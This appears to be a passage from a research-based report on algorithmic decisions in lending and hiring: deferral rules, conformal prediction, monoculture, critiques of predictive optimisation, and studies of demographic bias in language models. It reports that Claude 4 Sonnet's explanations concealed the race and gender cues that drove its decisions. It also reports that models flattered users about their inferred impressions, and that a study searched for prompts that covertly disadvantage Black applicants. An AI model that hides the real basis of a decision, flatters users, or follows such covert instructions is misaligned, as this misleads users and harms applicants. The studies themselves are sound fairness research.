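If the officer is right only half the time, a review is worth 0.4 − 5p. That beats approval only when p is above 12% and refusal only when p is below 8%, so the review band disappears. Even if reviews were free, this officer would do no better than a coin toss between approving and declining. At a price of 0.1 per case, the officer has to be right more than about 56% of the time for any review to be worthwhile.

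This all assumes that the officer's errors are independent of the score, so that the officer is right 80% of the time at every level of risk. That may be false. Cases in the middle of the range may have thin or contradictory files that are hard for anyone to judge. If the officer's accuracy on those files is 60%, the band shrinks to between 8.6% and 11.9%, even if accuracy over all files is 80%. An officer who sees the score may also go along with it, in which case the lender pays for a review and learns nothing new. A lender therefore needs to know how accurate its officers are on the cases it plans to send them.

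The score also has to be calibrated. Suppose the true risk is twice the stated risk. A lender without an officer approves everyone up to a stated 10%, and loses money on all those above a stated 5%. With an officer, it automatically approves only people below a stated 4.1%, whose true risk is at most 8.1%, so those loans still make a profit. The review band gives only partial protection, though, because the lender also reviews people it should decline. An applicant with a stated risk of 20% has a true risk of 40%, and each such review loses 0.34 when the lender expected to gain 0.18.

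### Abstaining and deferring

C. K. Chow's work in 1970 produced the oldest formal rule for passing cases on. It gives every error a penalty of 1 and every case passed on a fixed penalty c. If a system has probability q of being right, its expected penalty for answering is 1 − q, so it should answer only when q is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it answers when it is at least 80% sure. The rule needs calibrated probabilities and an agreed value of c. If both are right, no other rule has a lower average penalty.

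A low average cost can hide a worse service for some people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) found that abstaining on uncertain cases generally raises average accuracy but can widen the gap between groups. The trouble arises when a model is confidently wrong about one group. Suppose a model judges 1,000 people from a large group and 100 from a small one:

| | Large group | Small group |
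|---|---|---|
| Confident answers | 800, of which 40 wrong | 60, of which 24 wrong |
| Uncertain answers | 200, of which 100 wrong | 40, of which 12 wrong |
| Accuracy on everyone | 86% | 64% |
| Accuracy on confident answers only | 95% | 60% |

If the model abstains whenever it is uncertain, its overall accuracy on the cases it decides rises from 84% to about 93%, but the gap between the groups grows from 22 percentage points to 35. The paper also reports that abstention can work well when the model starts out equally accurate for every group.

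Chow's fixed cost also ignores who receives the case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind. If the model abstains when uncertain, it passes those cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. Their alternative, learning to defer, trains the model on the errors of the whole system, including the doctor's errors after a deferral. They prove that this method reduces to ordinary abstention when the human's expected loss is the same for every case. In the simplest form of learning to defer, the developer sets two thresholds on an existing score and sends everything between them to the human, much like the lender's review band.

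Learning to defer can also account for a biased reviewer by sending them fewer cases from the group they treat badly. Madras and colleagues tested three kinds of simulated decision-maker: an accurate one, a highly biased one and one whose accuracy varied between groups. Deferral improved accuracy, fairness or both. They simulated the humans because real decision data were hard to obtain, so these results don't show how well a model would adapt to real loan officers.

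*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) shows that when all errors are equally bad, the best rule is to defer to the expert whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about a case. To learn this rule, Mozannar and Sontag add "defer" to the model's possible answers. For each past case, training rewards the model for putting probability on the true answer and, if the expert was right, on "defer" as well.

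The developer should train the model and the deferral rule together. Suppose a simple model faces two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A model trained alone is trained to fit both groups and probably fits neither. If it is trained with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and specialise in the smaller one.

Their method is "consistent", which means that a model flexible enough to represent any rule would, with unlimited data, learn the best one. Real models can represent only some rules. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that training methods of this family are not guaranteed to find a perfect combination of prediction and deferral, even when one exists among the rules such a model can represent.

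A lender also has to put its real costs into the method. At a 10% risk of default, the prediction "will repay" is right 90% of the time and the officer only 80%, so a rule that counts errors equally would let the system decide. The earlier calculation sends the case to the officer because a bad loan costs nine times what a good one earns. Mozannar and Sontag's general formulation allows for unequal costs, but it is harder to get the data the method needs, which are past cases with both the expert's decision and the true outcome. Because of the selective labels problem, the lender can't observe whether applicants the officers refused would have repaid.

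### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a common version of it and use the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. With invented numbers, the steps are as follows:

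1. The clinic fits any model it likes to some of its past patients and keeps 99 others aside.
2. For each of those 99, it records how far the model's prediction was from the actual result.
3. To be right 90% of the time, it takes the 90th smallest of these errors, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose that error is 6 points.
4. If the model predicts a drop of 12 points for a new patient, the doctor tells the patient to expect a drop of between 6 and 18.

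The method works because the new patient's error is equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. The coverage guarantee needs no other assumptions about the population or the model. With a poor model, the ranges still have the promised coverage, but they are wide.

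For a loan, the set can contain "repay", "default" or both, and the lender can send applicants whose set contains both to an officer. However, past borrowers are not exchangeable with new applicants, because the lender approved all of the past ones. A recession would also break the exchangeability assumption.

The guarantee is an average over everyone the system assesses. Barber and colleagues point out that the doctor's statements could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25, if they were right often enough for older patients. The same can happen with outcomes. If 5% of borrowers default, a system that predicts repayment for every applicant is right 95% of the time and misses every defaulter.

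A stronger guarantee would give every individual a 95% chance of a correct range, whatever the population looks like. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that no useful method can provide this when features such as blood values vary continuously, because the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. The clinic has almost certainly never seen a patient exactly like the new one, and without further assumptions it cannot rule out that such patients respond differently.

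They then weaken the requirement to 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. One crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Errors would then affect 0.5% of patients, which is at most 5% of any such subgroup, even if all the errors fell within it. This makes the ranges very wide, and their main theorem is that no method can do much better.

A clinic can guarantee coverage for a few groups named in advance, such as patients under 25, by running the procedure separately on each. It needs enough past patients in every group, and even then equal coverage may not lead to equally good decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports three randomised experiments in which paid participants classified difficult examples with or without the help of prediction sets. The sets improved people's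 accuracy more for some groups of examples than for others, and equalising coverage made the difference larger. Raising coverage for a group on which the model is less accurate means putting more answers in each set, and a longer list helps people less. The researchers recommend equalising the average size of the sets instead.

### Refusals that people can undo

In the lender's calculation, a refusal is worth 0 because the lender neither gains nor loses, but the applicant may lose a great deal. Suppose a reliable borrower who is wrongly refused loses 2, and the lender counts that loss as its own. A refusal is then worth −2 × (1 − p), and a review is worth 0.3 − 2.2p because the officer also refuses some reliable people. The review band moves from 4.1–26.9% to about 9–55%, so the lender approves more people automatically and refuses far fewer without review. A default also harms the borrower,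 and counting that harm would lower both limits again.

How much harm an error does depends on whether someone can undo it. A patient called back for a needless second scan has a few anxious weeks, but needless surgery cannot be reversed. The same error rate may therefore be acceptable in a system that orders scans but not in one that orders operations.

Allowing appeals can be worthwhile even where routine review is not. At a 30% risk of default, reviewing everyone loses the lender 0.08 per applicant on the original costs. Suppose the lender instead refuses 1,000 such people automatically and invites appeals. If half of the 700 reliable borrowers appeal but only a quarter of the other 300 do, the officer hears 425 cases and approves 280 people who will repay and 15 who will default. After the cost of the reviews, the lender gains about 102. It gains because reliable borrowers were more likely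 to appeal, so the decision to appeal gave it information that the score did not contain. If half of each group appealed, it would lose 40. Successful appeals also give the lender repayment records for people it would otherwise have refused, which helps with selective labels.

### When many firms use one system

A refused applicant can also try elsewhere. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly refuses a reliable borrower 20% of the time. All three will refuse the same borrower in 0.8% of cases if their errors are independent, but in 20% of cases if they use the same system and the same file. Researchers call this reliance on a shared system algorithmic monoculture.

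In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that the moral problem with arbitrary decisions lies in their repetition across many employers. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is acting arbitrarily, because the rule doesn't serve the employer's own aims. They argue that this alone usually doesn't wrong the applicant, who has no general right to a sensible decision from a private firm. But if every employer in a sector uses the same rule, some people are shut out of opportunities across that sector. Harm on that scale needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A system can meet every standard of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals everywhere. Creel and Hellman therefore propose adding some randomness, so that the same people are not rejected every time.

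Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not firms share an algorithm. When firms share one, the runner-up at the first firm is the top remaining candidate at the next. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and each algorithm ranks the candidates at random. Any given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings if the firms share an algorithm, and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings if they don't, which is a one-in-three chance either way.

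This reply is weaker for loans than for jobs. Lenders can approve everyone who clears a threshold, so the number of loans depends on the scores. Hedden and Raghavan themselves accept that, with a fixed threshold for all firms, an applicant has a better chance when the firms use different algorithms.

They are more persuaded by the objection that a shared algorithm wastes information. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed how this can happen in a model with two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If both use human evaluators whose first choices differ, the second firm gets its own evaluator's first choice, which may be better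 on average.

Their theorem says that, under two conditions, two firms can each do best by adopting an algorithm more accurate than human evaluators, whatever the other does, even though they would hire better people overall if both used humans. Such an algorithm exists for any level of human accuracy. The first condition is that an evaluator's first choice is better on average than its second, even when another equally accurate evaluator disagrees about the first. The second is that a firm does better when its competitor is less accurate. A sufficiently accurate algorithm still improves hiring. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single system combining many different algorithms could recover the lost information, though they doubt this is practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the total loss in a related hiring model and concludes that the risk to overall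 welfare does not seem grave.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured how often real applicants were rejected repeatedly. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position scores how closely their play resembles that of the employer's current staff. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendations, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. If each decision were independent and had the average rejection rate, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' baseline, which uses the actual rejection rate for each position, was also below the observed rate at every number of applications.

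Pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance can affect later applications. When researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of its models, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. But if applicants chose among positions like those they had actually applied for, they needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

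These figures don't separate shared mistakes from shared recognition of weak candidates, because the data don't record how well anyone would have done the job. The researchers also compared their results with those of an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to large American firms and found rejections that looked independent. The comparison is limited because the experimenters had made the invented applicants equally attractive, which left little real difference in quality for firms to agree on.

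Buying from different vendors may not stop systems from making the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of that agreement must be correct, since every firm should reject an unqualified applicant.

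### The argument against predicting individuals

Some critics object to these systems however well an organisation chooses its thresholds. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define predictive optimisation as the use of machine learning to predict someone's future and decide about that person accordingly. Credit scoring fits the definition, as does hiring software that predicts job performance. A system that looks for a tumour already present in a scan does not. Their argument runs roughly like this:

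1. To be legitimate, a system that makes important decisions about people must at least achieve the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that its developers promise.
2. Seven flaws prevent such systems from doing so.
3. The flaws come from steps that all these systems share, so a new system will probably have them too.
4. Developers cannot engineer the flaws away without losing what made prediction attractive.
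5. People should therefore presume that a new system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

Three of the seven flaws are the gap between proxy and target, changes in the population, and unequal error rates between groups. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to drop out because of failing grades or because the family is moving, and extra tuition helps only in the first case. The decision can also change the outcome. For example, a lender who charges a risky borrower more makes default more likely.

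The remaining flaws concern accuracy, gaming and appeals. Social outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Wang and colleagues examine a proposal to withhold hip and knee replacements from the patients most likely to die within a year. The policy would have avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived. Applicants also learn to game whatever the system measures, for example by filling a résumé with words from the advertisement. A person can contest a decision only with an explanation, access to the data and someone to hear the case, and paying for these reduces the savings from automation. None of the eight systems Wang and colleagues studied seemed to provide these adequately.

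The evidence for the third premise is a table of those eight systems against the seven flaws. All 56 entries have some support, but much of it is partial or circumstantial. All seven entries for Velogica, a life-insurance tool, have only this weaker support. The researchers also chose systems that were consequential and well documented. Their table is good evidence that the flaws are common, but weaker evidence that they are inherent.

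The fourth premise is partly a matter of definition. Wang and colleagues accept that developers could test the effects of decisions directly or use simple models that people can contest, but say that each change moves a system slightly away from predictive optimisation. A lender that tested its loan terms in a trial, published a short scoring formula and heard appeals would have answered several of the objections, and would still be using predictions to make decisions about individuals.

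The main reply is that human decision-makers also predict. A loan officer who turns someone down is predicting a default, usually without recording a probability that anyone could check. Most of the seven flaws apply to the officer too, including selective labels and unequal error rates. Candidates can also game interviews by rehearsing for them. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgment as noisy, costly and biased. On this view, an employer that replaces an imperfect system with unstructured interviews may make more errors and have fewer records of them.

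People do not always predict worse than automated systems, however. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison in which participants with little or no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, and a formula with two inputs was nearly as accurate as COMPAS, which had access to 137. People and systems need to be compared separately for each task. The researchers' position allows for this, since they say a predictive system may be legitimate if no alternative avoids its flaws without causing other serious harms. All four later co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which deals with the gap between predicting an outcome and changing it.

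The remaining dispute is mostly about who has to produce the evidence. The organisation can reasonably be asked to do so, because it holds data that the people it refuses don't have. Wang and colleagues set a lower bar for private firms, partly because a rejected job applicant can try other employers that use different criteria. The pymetrics results weaken that argument where many employers buy from the same vendor.

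Organisations also have options besides software and human judgment. Wang and colleagues suggest published categories, like those that American states used for the first COVID-19 vaccines. People could see when their turn would come and argue about whether health workers should go first. They also suggest partial lotteries, in which an organisation draws at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. If an employer has 60 qualified applicants for 20 interviews, and neither its software nor its recruiters can tell which of them would do the job best, a draw would choose candidates as good as those either would pick, at almost no cost, and would keep the same people from losing every time.

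## How language models weigh a person's competence, kindness and honesty

When a language model rates a person, users can't see which facts about that person produced the rating. Researchers find out by describing the same person many times, changing one detail at a time, and recording how the rating changes. Some also examine the calculations inside the model.

### Five decisions about trust

Lerman and Dover studied "emulated" trust, the trust implied by a model's advice about someone, in five situations: an employee rating a senior manager, a person lending to a friend who is starting a business, a donor giving to a charity's founder, a young woman joining a guide on a dangerous trip, and a mother leaving her child with a babysitter. The work has since appeared in *Proceedings of the Royal Society A*, according to Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026).

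Each simulation was a conversation with three messages. In the loan scenario they went as follows:

1. The first message described the friend as 20, 40 or 60 years old, male or female, and Christian, Jewish or Muslim. It added descriptions that suggested high or low competence, benevolence and integrity, and asked about the friend's chances of success.
2. The second asked for an exact loan amount, as a single number, with a best guess if the model did not know.
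3. The third asked the model to rate 17 statements about the friend from 1 to 5, such as "They are well qualified to manage a business". The researchers averaged these ratings into a score for each trait.

These options make 144 descriptions. The researchers ran each one 12 times with five models in each of the five scenarios, for a total of 43,200 simulations. They also recruited 1,000 people, about 200 per scenario, and asked each the same questions about one of 36 descriptions.

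Models and human raters both gave higher scores to people described as more competent, kinder or more honest, but the models used more of the scale. For the senior manager, the gap in scores between the high-competence and low-competence versions averaged 3.58 points for the models and 1.57 for the human raters, out of a possible 4.

### Who gets the larger loan

The competence score correlated with loan size at 0.36 to 0.61 in the models and 0.18 in people, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. For integrity, the correlations were 0.25 to 0.59 in the models and 0.11 in people, though the correlation in people could be due to chance.

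The next table gives the estimated change in the loan, in dollars, for each difference in the friend, with the other differences held fixed. A dagger marks estimates too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The last row gives the share of the variation in loans that the listed differences together explain.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini | Gemini 2 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
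| One more point of competence | 16,500 | 5,900 | 17,600 | 7,200 | 10,800 | 4,100 |
| One more point of integrity | 9,900 | 4,800 | 10,300 | 11,500 | 14,000 | 8,900 |
| One more point of benevolence | −1,900 | −500 | −5,600 | 500† | −1,300† | −7,500 |
| Man, not woman | 5,400 | 2,700 | 7,300 | 1,900 | 7,700 | −4,300† |
| Aged 60, not 20 | 23,200 | 16,600 | 34,700 | 10,800 | 14,500 | −4,200† |
| Jewish, not Christian | 3,000† | 1,700 | 13,900 | 2,600 | 13,100 | 4,500† |
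| Muslim, not Christian | −6,200 | −5,000 | −600† | −300† | 900† | 3,700† |
| Variation explained | 54% | 64% | 57% | 53% | 23% | 4% |

All five models suggested larger loans for men, by about $5,000 on average. Jewish applicants got roughly $2,000 to $14,000 more than Christian ones, and two models suggested $5,000 to $6,200 less for Muslims. Age mattered far more than gender. GPT-5 added more for being 60 instead of 20 than for one extra point of competence. Its estimates imply that a Christian man of 60 would get about $34,700 more than a Muslim woman of 20 with the same trait scores, which is more than two extra points of competence would add.

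These figures may understate the demographic effects. If a model also rates older people as more competent, the extra money it suggests for that reason is counted under competence rather than age.

Friends who scored higher on kindness received slightly larger loans from most models, because they also tended to score higher on integrity. When the analysis held integrity and competence fixed, three of the models and the human participants lent less to kinder people. Perhaps they expected a generous owner to run a less profitable business, but the experiment did not test this.

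Outside the two money scenarios, demographics made much less difference. They barely affected ratings of the manager, and the largest gender effect on babysitting was about ten minutes. Gemini 2 Flash was an exception, recommending about 18 fewer days on the dangerous trip with a 60-year-old guide than with a 20-year-old one.

The models also differed. A point of kindness cost the borrower $5,600 with o3-mini and $500 with GPT-4o mini, so a lender that switched models could change who gets the larger loans without changing its policy.

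### Separate traits and the halo effect

A halo effect occurs when a good impression of someone in one respect raises the ratings they get in others. The experiment can reveal this effect because the researchers combined the traits in every possible way, so a competent friend was no more likely than an incompetent one to be honest. If the ratings of two traits are still correlated, the cause must be the rater or overlap in the wording.

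In people's ratings of the borrower, benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.48 to 0.72 in the models' ratings. For the manager, the correlation was 0.72 in people's ratings and 0.13 to 0.57 in the models'. Competence and benevolence correlated at 0.39 in people's ratings of the manager and at close to zero in most of the models'. Lerman and Dover conclude that people form an overall impression of a "good person", while the models' ratings are closer to the textbook theory, in which the three parts of trustworthiness can vary independently. In one exception, the borrower's competence and integrity correlated slightly more strongly in Gemini 2 Flash's ratings than in people's.

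Separate scores would help an employer who wants a rating of an accountant's skill that isn't affected by a pleasant manner. But they aren't necessarily more accurate. Outside the experiment, kind people may also be more honest on average, and a rater who assumes so would sometimes be right.

### Limits of the comparison with people

The contrast between models and people is weaker than it appears in the table. Each model judged every description 12 times, while each person judged one description once. The 4% figure for people therefore includes the disagreement among 200 individuals about what a normal loan is, and they were told no income, business plan or currency. One person who answered repeatedly might be nearly as consistent as a model.

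The same mismatch could make the halo effect look larger than it is. If some participants rate everyone generously and others rate everyone harshly, the scores for competence, kindness and honesty will rise and fall together, even if no participant's view of one trait affects their view of another.

The human sample is also too small to show that people are less biased than the models about gender. Participants lent women about $4,300 more than men, but this difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the study could easily have missed a human bias nearly as large as the models' average. The gap between people and models on age is harder to dismiss, because every model added at least $10,800 for a 60-year-old, while the estimate for people was slightly negative.

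Lerman and Dover also note that different wording might have produced different answers, and that asking for the loan and the trait ratings in one conversation could have inflated the correlations, since a model that has just suggested a large loan may then produce ratings to match. This second problem is less likely to affect the age, gender and religion results because the researchers assigned those details themselves.

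The paper's main text labels the Google models as Gemini 2.5, but its detailed loan results come from the older Gemini 2 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all five models tested. The problem may persist in them, since GPT-5, the newest of the three OpenAI models, had larger age and gender effects than GPT-4o mini.

### What realistic detail does

When a prompt contains little information about an applicant, a model may treat age as a proxy for savings and experience, and the effect could shrink once the prompt includes a credit history. But added detail can also make bias worse, as Karvonen and Marks found for hiring (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They gave language models real IT résumés, changed the names to suggest a different race or gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included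 an instruction not to discriminate.

With a simple prompt, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in the four open models tested. The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's public careers page. The gap in Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking these commercial models to reason first removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any test was 12 points.

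The bias consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. It persisted after the researchers deleted every phrase about diversity from Meta's text. In Lerman and Dover's loan scenario the models favoured men, so an employer or lender cannot assume that a bias found in one kind of decision will favour the same group in another.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. The model's written explanations never mentioned either. They discussed experience and skills in ordinary terms, so a recruiter could not have learned from them that race or gender had affected the decision.

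Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. The researchers added membership of a college's alumni group to anonymous résumés. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. College names also indicate prestige, so this result alone does not prove that the models inferred race.

### Editing race and gender out of the calculation

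A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in one layer after another before it produces an answer. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If texts about Black and white candidates tend to lie in different places, the line between the two averages is a "race direction". Karvonen and Marks used this to remove the information:

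1. They ran the model on invented decision scenarios that differed in race or gender and averaged the activations for each group, separately in every layer.
2. They subtracted one average from the other, adjusted for how much each number normally varies, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives the direction u.
3. They measured how far along u each group's average lies and took the midpoint, b.
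4. While the model read a real résumé, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Here v · u is the position of v along the direction. Suppose the average is 3 for white candidates and 1 for Black candidates, so b is 2. Résumés at 2.7 and 0.8 both move to 2. The parts of v at right angles to the direction do not change. The researchers applied one such correction for race and another for gender.

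The edit usually cut the gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. It also reduced the gap between colleges, although the researchers had found the direction using other texts. This supports the view that the models had inferred race from the college. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma 3 models. Average acceptance rates in previously unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points.

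To do this, an employer needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell models through an online service do not normally provide. The study covered only two racial groups and two genders, and its prompts generally lacked a detailed job description. Equal interview rates are not evidence that the model picks the people who would do the job best.

A correction may also fail to transfer to a new task. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, located race in the activations of small models making university admissions decisions and tried the same correction on hiring. It cut their measure of bias by 63% in a Gemma model, from 7.28 to 2.67, but did little in Llama 3.2. They conclude that models represent race differently for different decisions. Karvonen and Marks had more success with larger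 models and another method, but a user would still have to test the correction on their own task.

### Equal decisions, with race still represented

A model can treat two groups equally and still carry a usable signal of race. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, identical except that one name suggested a Black applicant and the other a white applicant. The model approved 27.1% of the applications with Black-sounding names and 27.3% of those with white-sounding names. Yet the average difference between the model's activations for the two groups grew through the layers until the last one, where it almost disappeared.

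To test whether this difference could affect decisions, the researchers multiplied it and added it back. Adding it at 40 times its normal size in the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for white-sounding names into refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction had little effect. In another model, Qwen 2.5, decisions for Black-sounding names changed most easily.

This is weaker evidence of hidden prejudice than it first appears. The natural difference was only about 1% of the size of the activations, and no real name would produce a difference 40 times as large. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect when multiplied by 40, but they were also smaller to begin with, so the resulting change to the activations was smaller.

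Their experiment with instructions is closer to what could happen at a bank. They had a second language model search for wording that would put applicants with Black-sounding names at a disadvantage without mentioning race. Under the most effective instructions, the model approved 38% of applicants with white-sounding names and 10% of those with Black-sounding names, although their finances were identical. Under the least effective of the four final versions, the rates were 20% and 18%. The two most effective versions told the model to consider the applicant's name, so a lender could prevent this use of names by withholding them and reviewing its instructions. The researchers also created a bias by training only 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters. A test that finds no bias therefore applies only to the model version and instructions tested, and the lender needs a new test when either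 changes.

### Looking for impressions of character

Researchers use similar methods to look for a model's impressions of character. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something about a text, such as whether the writer seems kind, from the model's activations alone. If it succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Tracing the Latent Threads*, a 2026 study of race and ethnicity cues, therefore uses probes and also changes individual units of the network to test whether they affect what the model does.

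*Artificial Impressions* (Deas and McKeown, 2025) examined how three small models represent users' warmth and competence. Each model wrote roughly 275,000 messages from imaginary users with assigned traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and the researchers trained probes on the activations those messages produced. The best probes identified warmth with 80–90% accuracy and competence with 75–85%. When a supposed user asked the models directly for their impression, the models nearly always gave a flattering answer, so their accuracy was close to chance. A recruiter who wants to know what a model has inferred about a candidate can't rely on asking it.

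The same probes gave lower competence scores to texts in African American Language, a variety of English associated with many Black Americans, than to matched texts in the English of white Americans. Warmth scores were also lower, but the difference was smaller. Deas and McKeown did not test hiring, so it is unknown whether the wording of a cover letter would affect a hiring decision. They found that lower competence scores for real users' messages predicted more hedging in the models' replies.

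Trustworthiness has proved harder to detect. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, studied 1,400 personal accounts of purchases that readers had rated for trustworthiness. Their best probes in three models were right 62–67% of the time. These figures may be too high, because the researchers picked the best result from many parts of each network and tested on only about 280 accounts. The activations also reflected whether writers expressed certainty, felt fairly treated and accepted responsibility. A model that relied on such cues could favour a confident liar over a hesitant but truthful applicant. The ratings measured only how trustworthy the writers seemed, and nobody checked whether their accounts were true.

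### Reading honesty from a face

Some developers try to judge honesty from video. Suen, Hung and colleagues (2024) report in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* that their system does this much better than professional interviewers. They studied real applicants to a Taiwanese company who used their phones to record answers to five questions. Software tracked 468 points on each face, and a neural network learned to predict a score from face and head movements. The system used no sound, so the study provides no evidence that software can detect dishonesty from a voice.

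"Lying" in the title means what applicants admitted afterwards in a confidential questionnaire, where they rated how far they had invented or embellished qualities and how far they had covered up unfavourable facts. The researchers argue that only applicants know whether they did these things, and that they had no reason to fake answers the employer would never see. But an applicant who deceived both the interviewer and the researchers would count as honest. Each applicant also received one score per tactic for the whole interview, so the system cannot identify which answer was false.

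The system explained 91% of the variation in honest self-presentation and 84% of the variation in deceptive self-presentation. The data came from videos of 121 applicants, which the researchers cut into 1,331 five-minute clips, each sharing four minutes with the next. The paper describes a random split into training and test data but no step to keep each person's clips in the same set. If clips of the same person were in both sets, the network could have scored well by recognising faces and reproducing the scores it had learned for them.

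A second test avoided this problem by using 30 new applicants. The system's scores correlated with the applicants' own at 0.53 to 0.72, explaining between 28% and 52% of the variation. With only 30 people, a measured correlation of 0.53 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.75. Thirty human-resources professionals each judged three of the videos. Their ratings correlated with the applicants' own scores at only −0.26 to 0.15, and they hardly agreed with one another. The system did better on this task, but it had been trained on 121 people's questionnaire answers, and the professionals had no such training.

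The paper acknowledges several objections from psychology. Facial movements are unreliable guides to emotion because they vary with culture, context and the individual. Researchers still disagree about which features distinguish lies from truth, and self-reports can be biased. Interviewers often mistake anxiety for deceit, and the network may have learned to do the same. Applicants with higher scores for neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, reported more deception. The researchers cite this as support for the questionnaire, but another face-reading model had assigned the personality scores. The link could therefore mean that both systems respond to the same nervous mannerisms.

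Even a fairly accurate lie detector would accuse many honest people. Suen and colleagues cite iBorderCtrl, a European project to detect deception at borders. Its developers reported that it correctly identified about 76% of honest and 74% of deceptive people in a sample of 32 volunteers. If 50 out of 1,000 applicants were lying, a system with those rates would catch 37 of them and wrongly flag about 230 honest applicants. Suen and colleagues advise employers to tell applicants about the analysis and to use its scores only to choose follow-up questions. That is safer than using the scores to reject people, but an honest applicant who looks nervous might still face a more suspicious interview.

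## What audits with invented applications found

In a correspondence audit, researchers submit similar applications with different personal signals, usually names, and compare the responses. In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Employers called back about 6.5% of applicants with Black-sounding names and 9.7% of those with white-sounding names. In the 83,000-application experiment mentioned earlier, published in 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters applied to 108 large American firms and found a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Differences in qualifications cannot explain such gaps, because the researchers assign the names themselves.

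The method suits language models, since a researcher can submit the same application many times, each in a fresh conversation. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, wrote 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings and asked 14 models whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in all but 1,396 pairs. It passed only the white-sounding name in 953 of those and only the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points. To check that such a gap isn't chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the split pairs. If names made no difference, the two counts, b and c, should be about equal, and

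(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

should rarely exceed 3.84. Here it is about 186.

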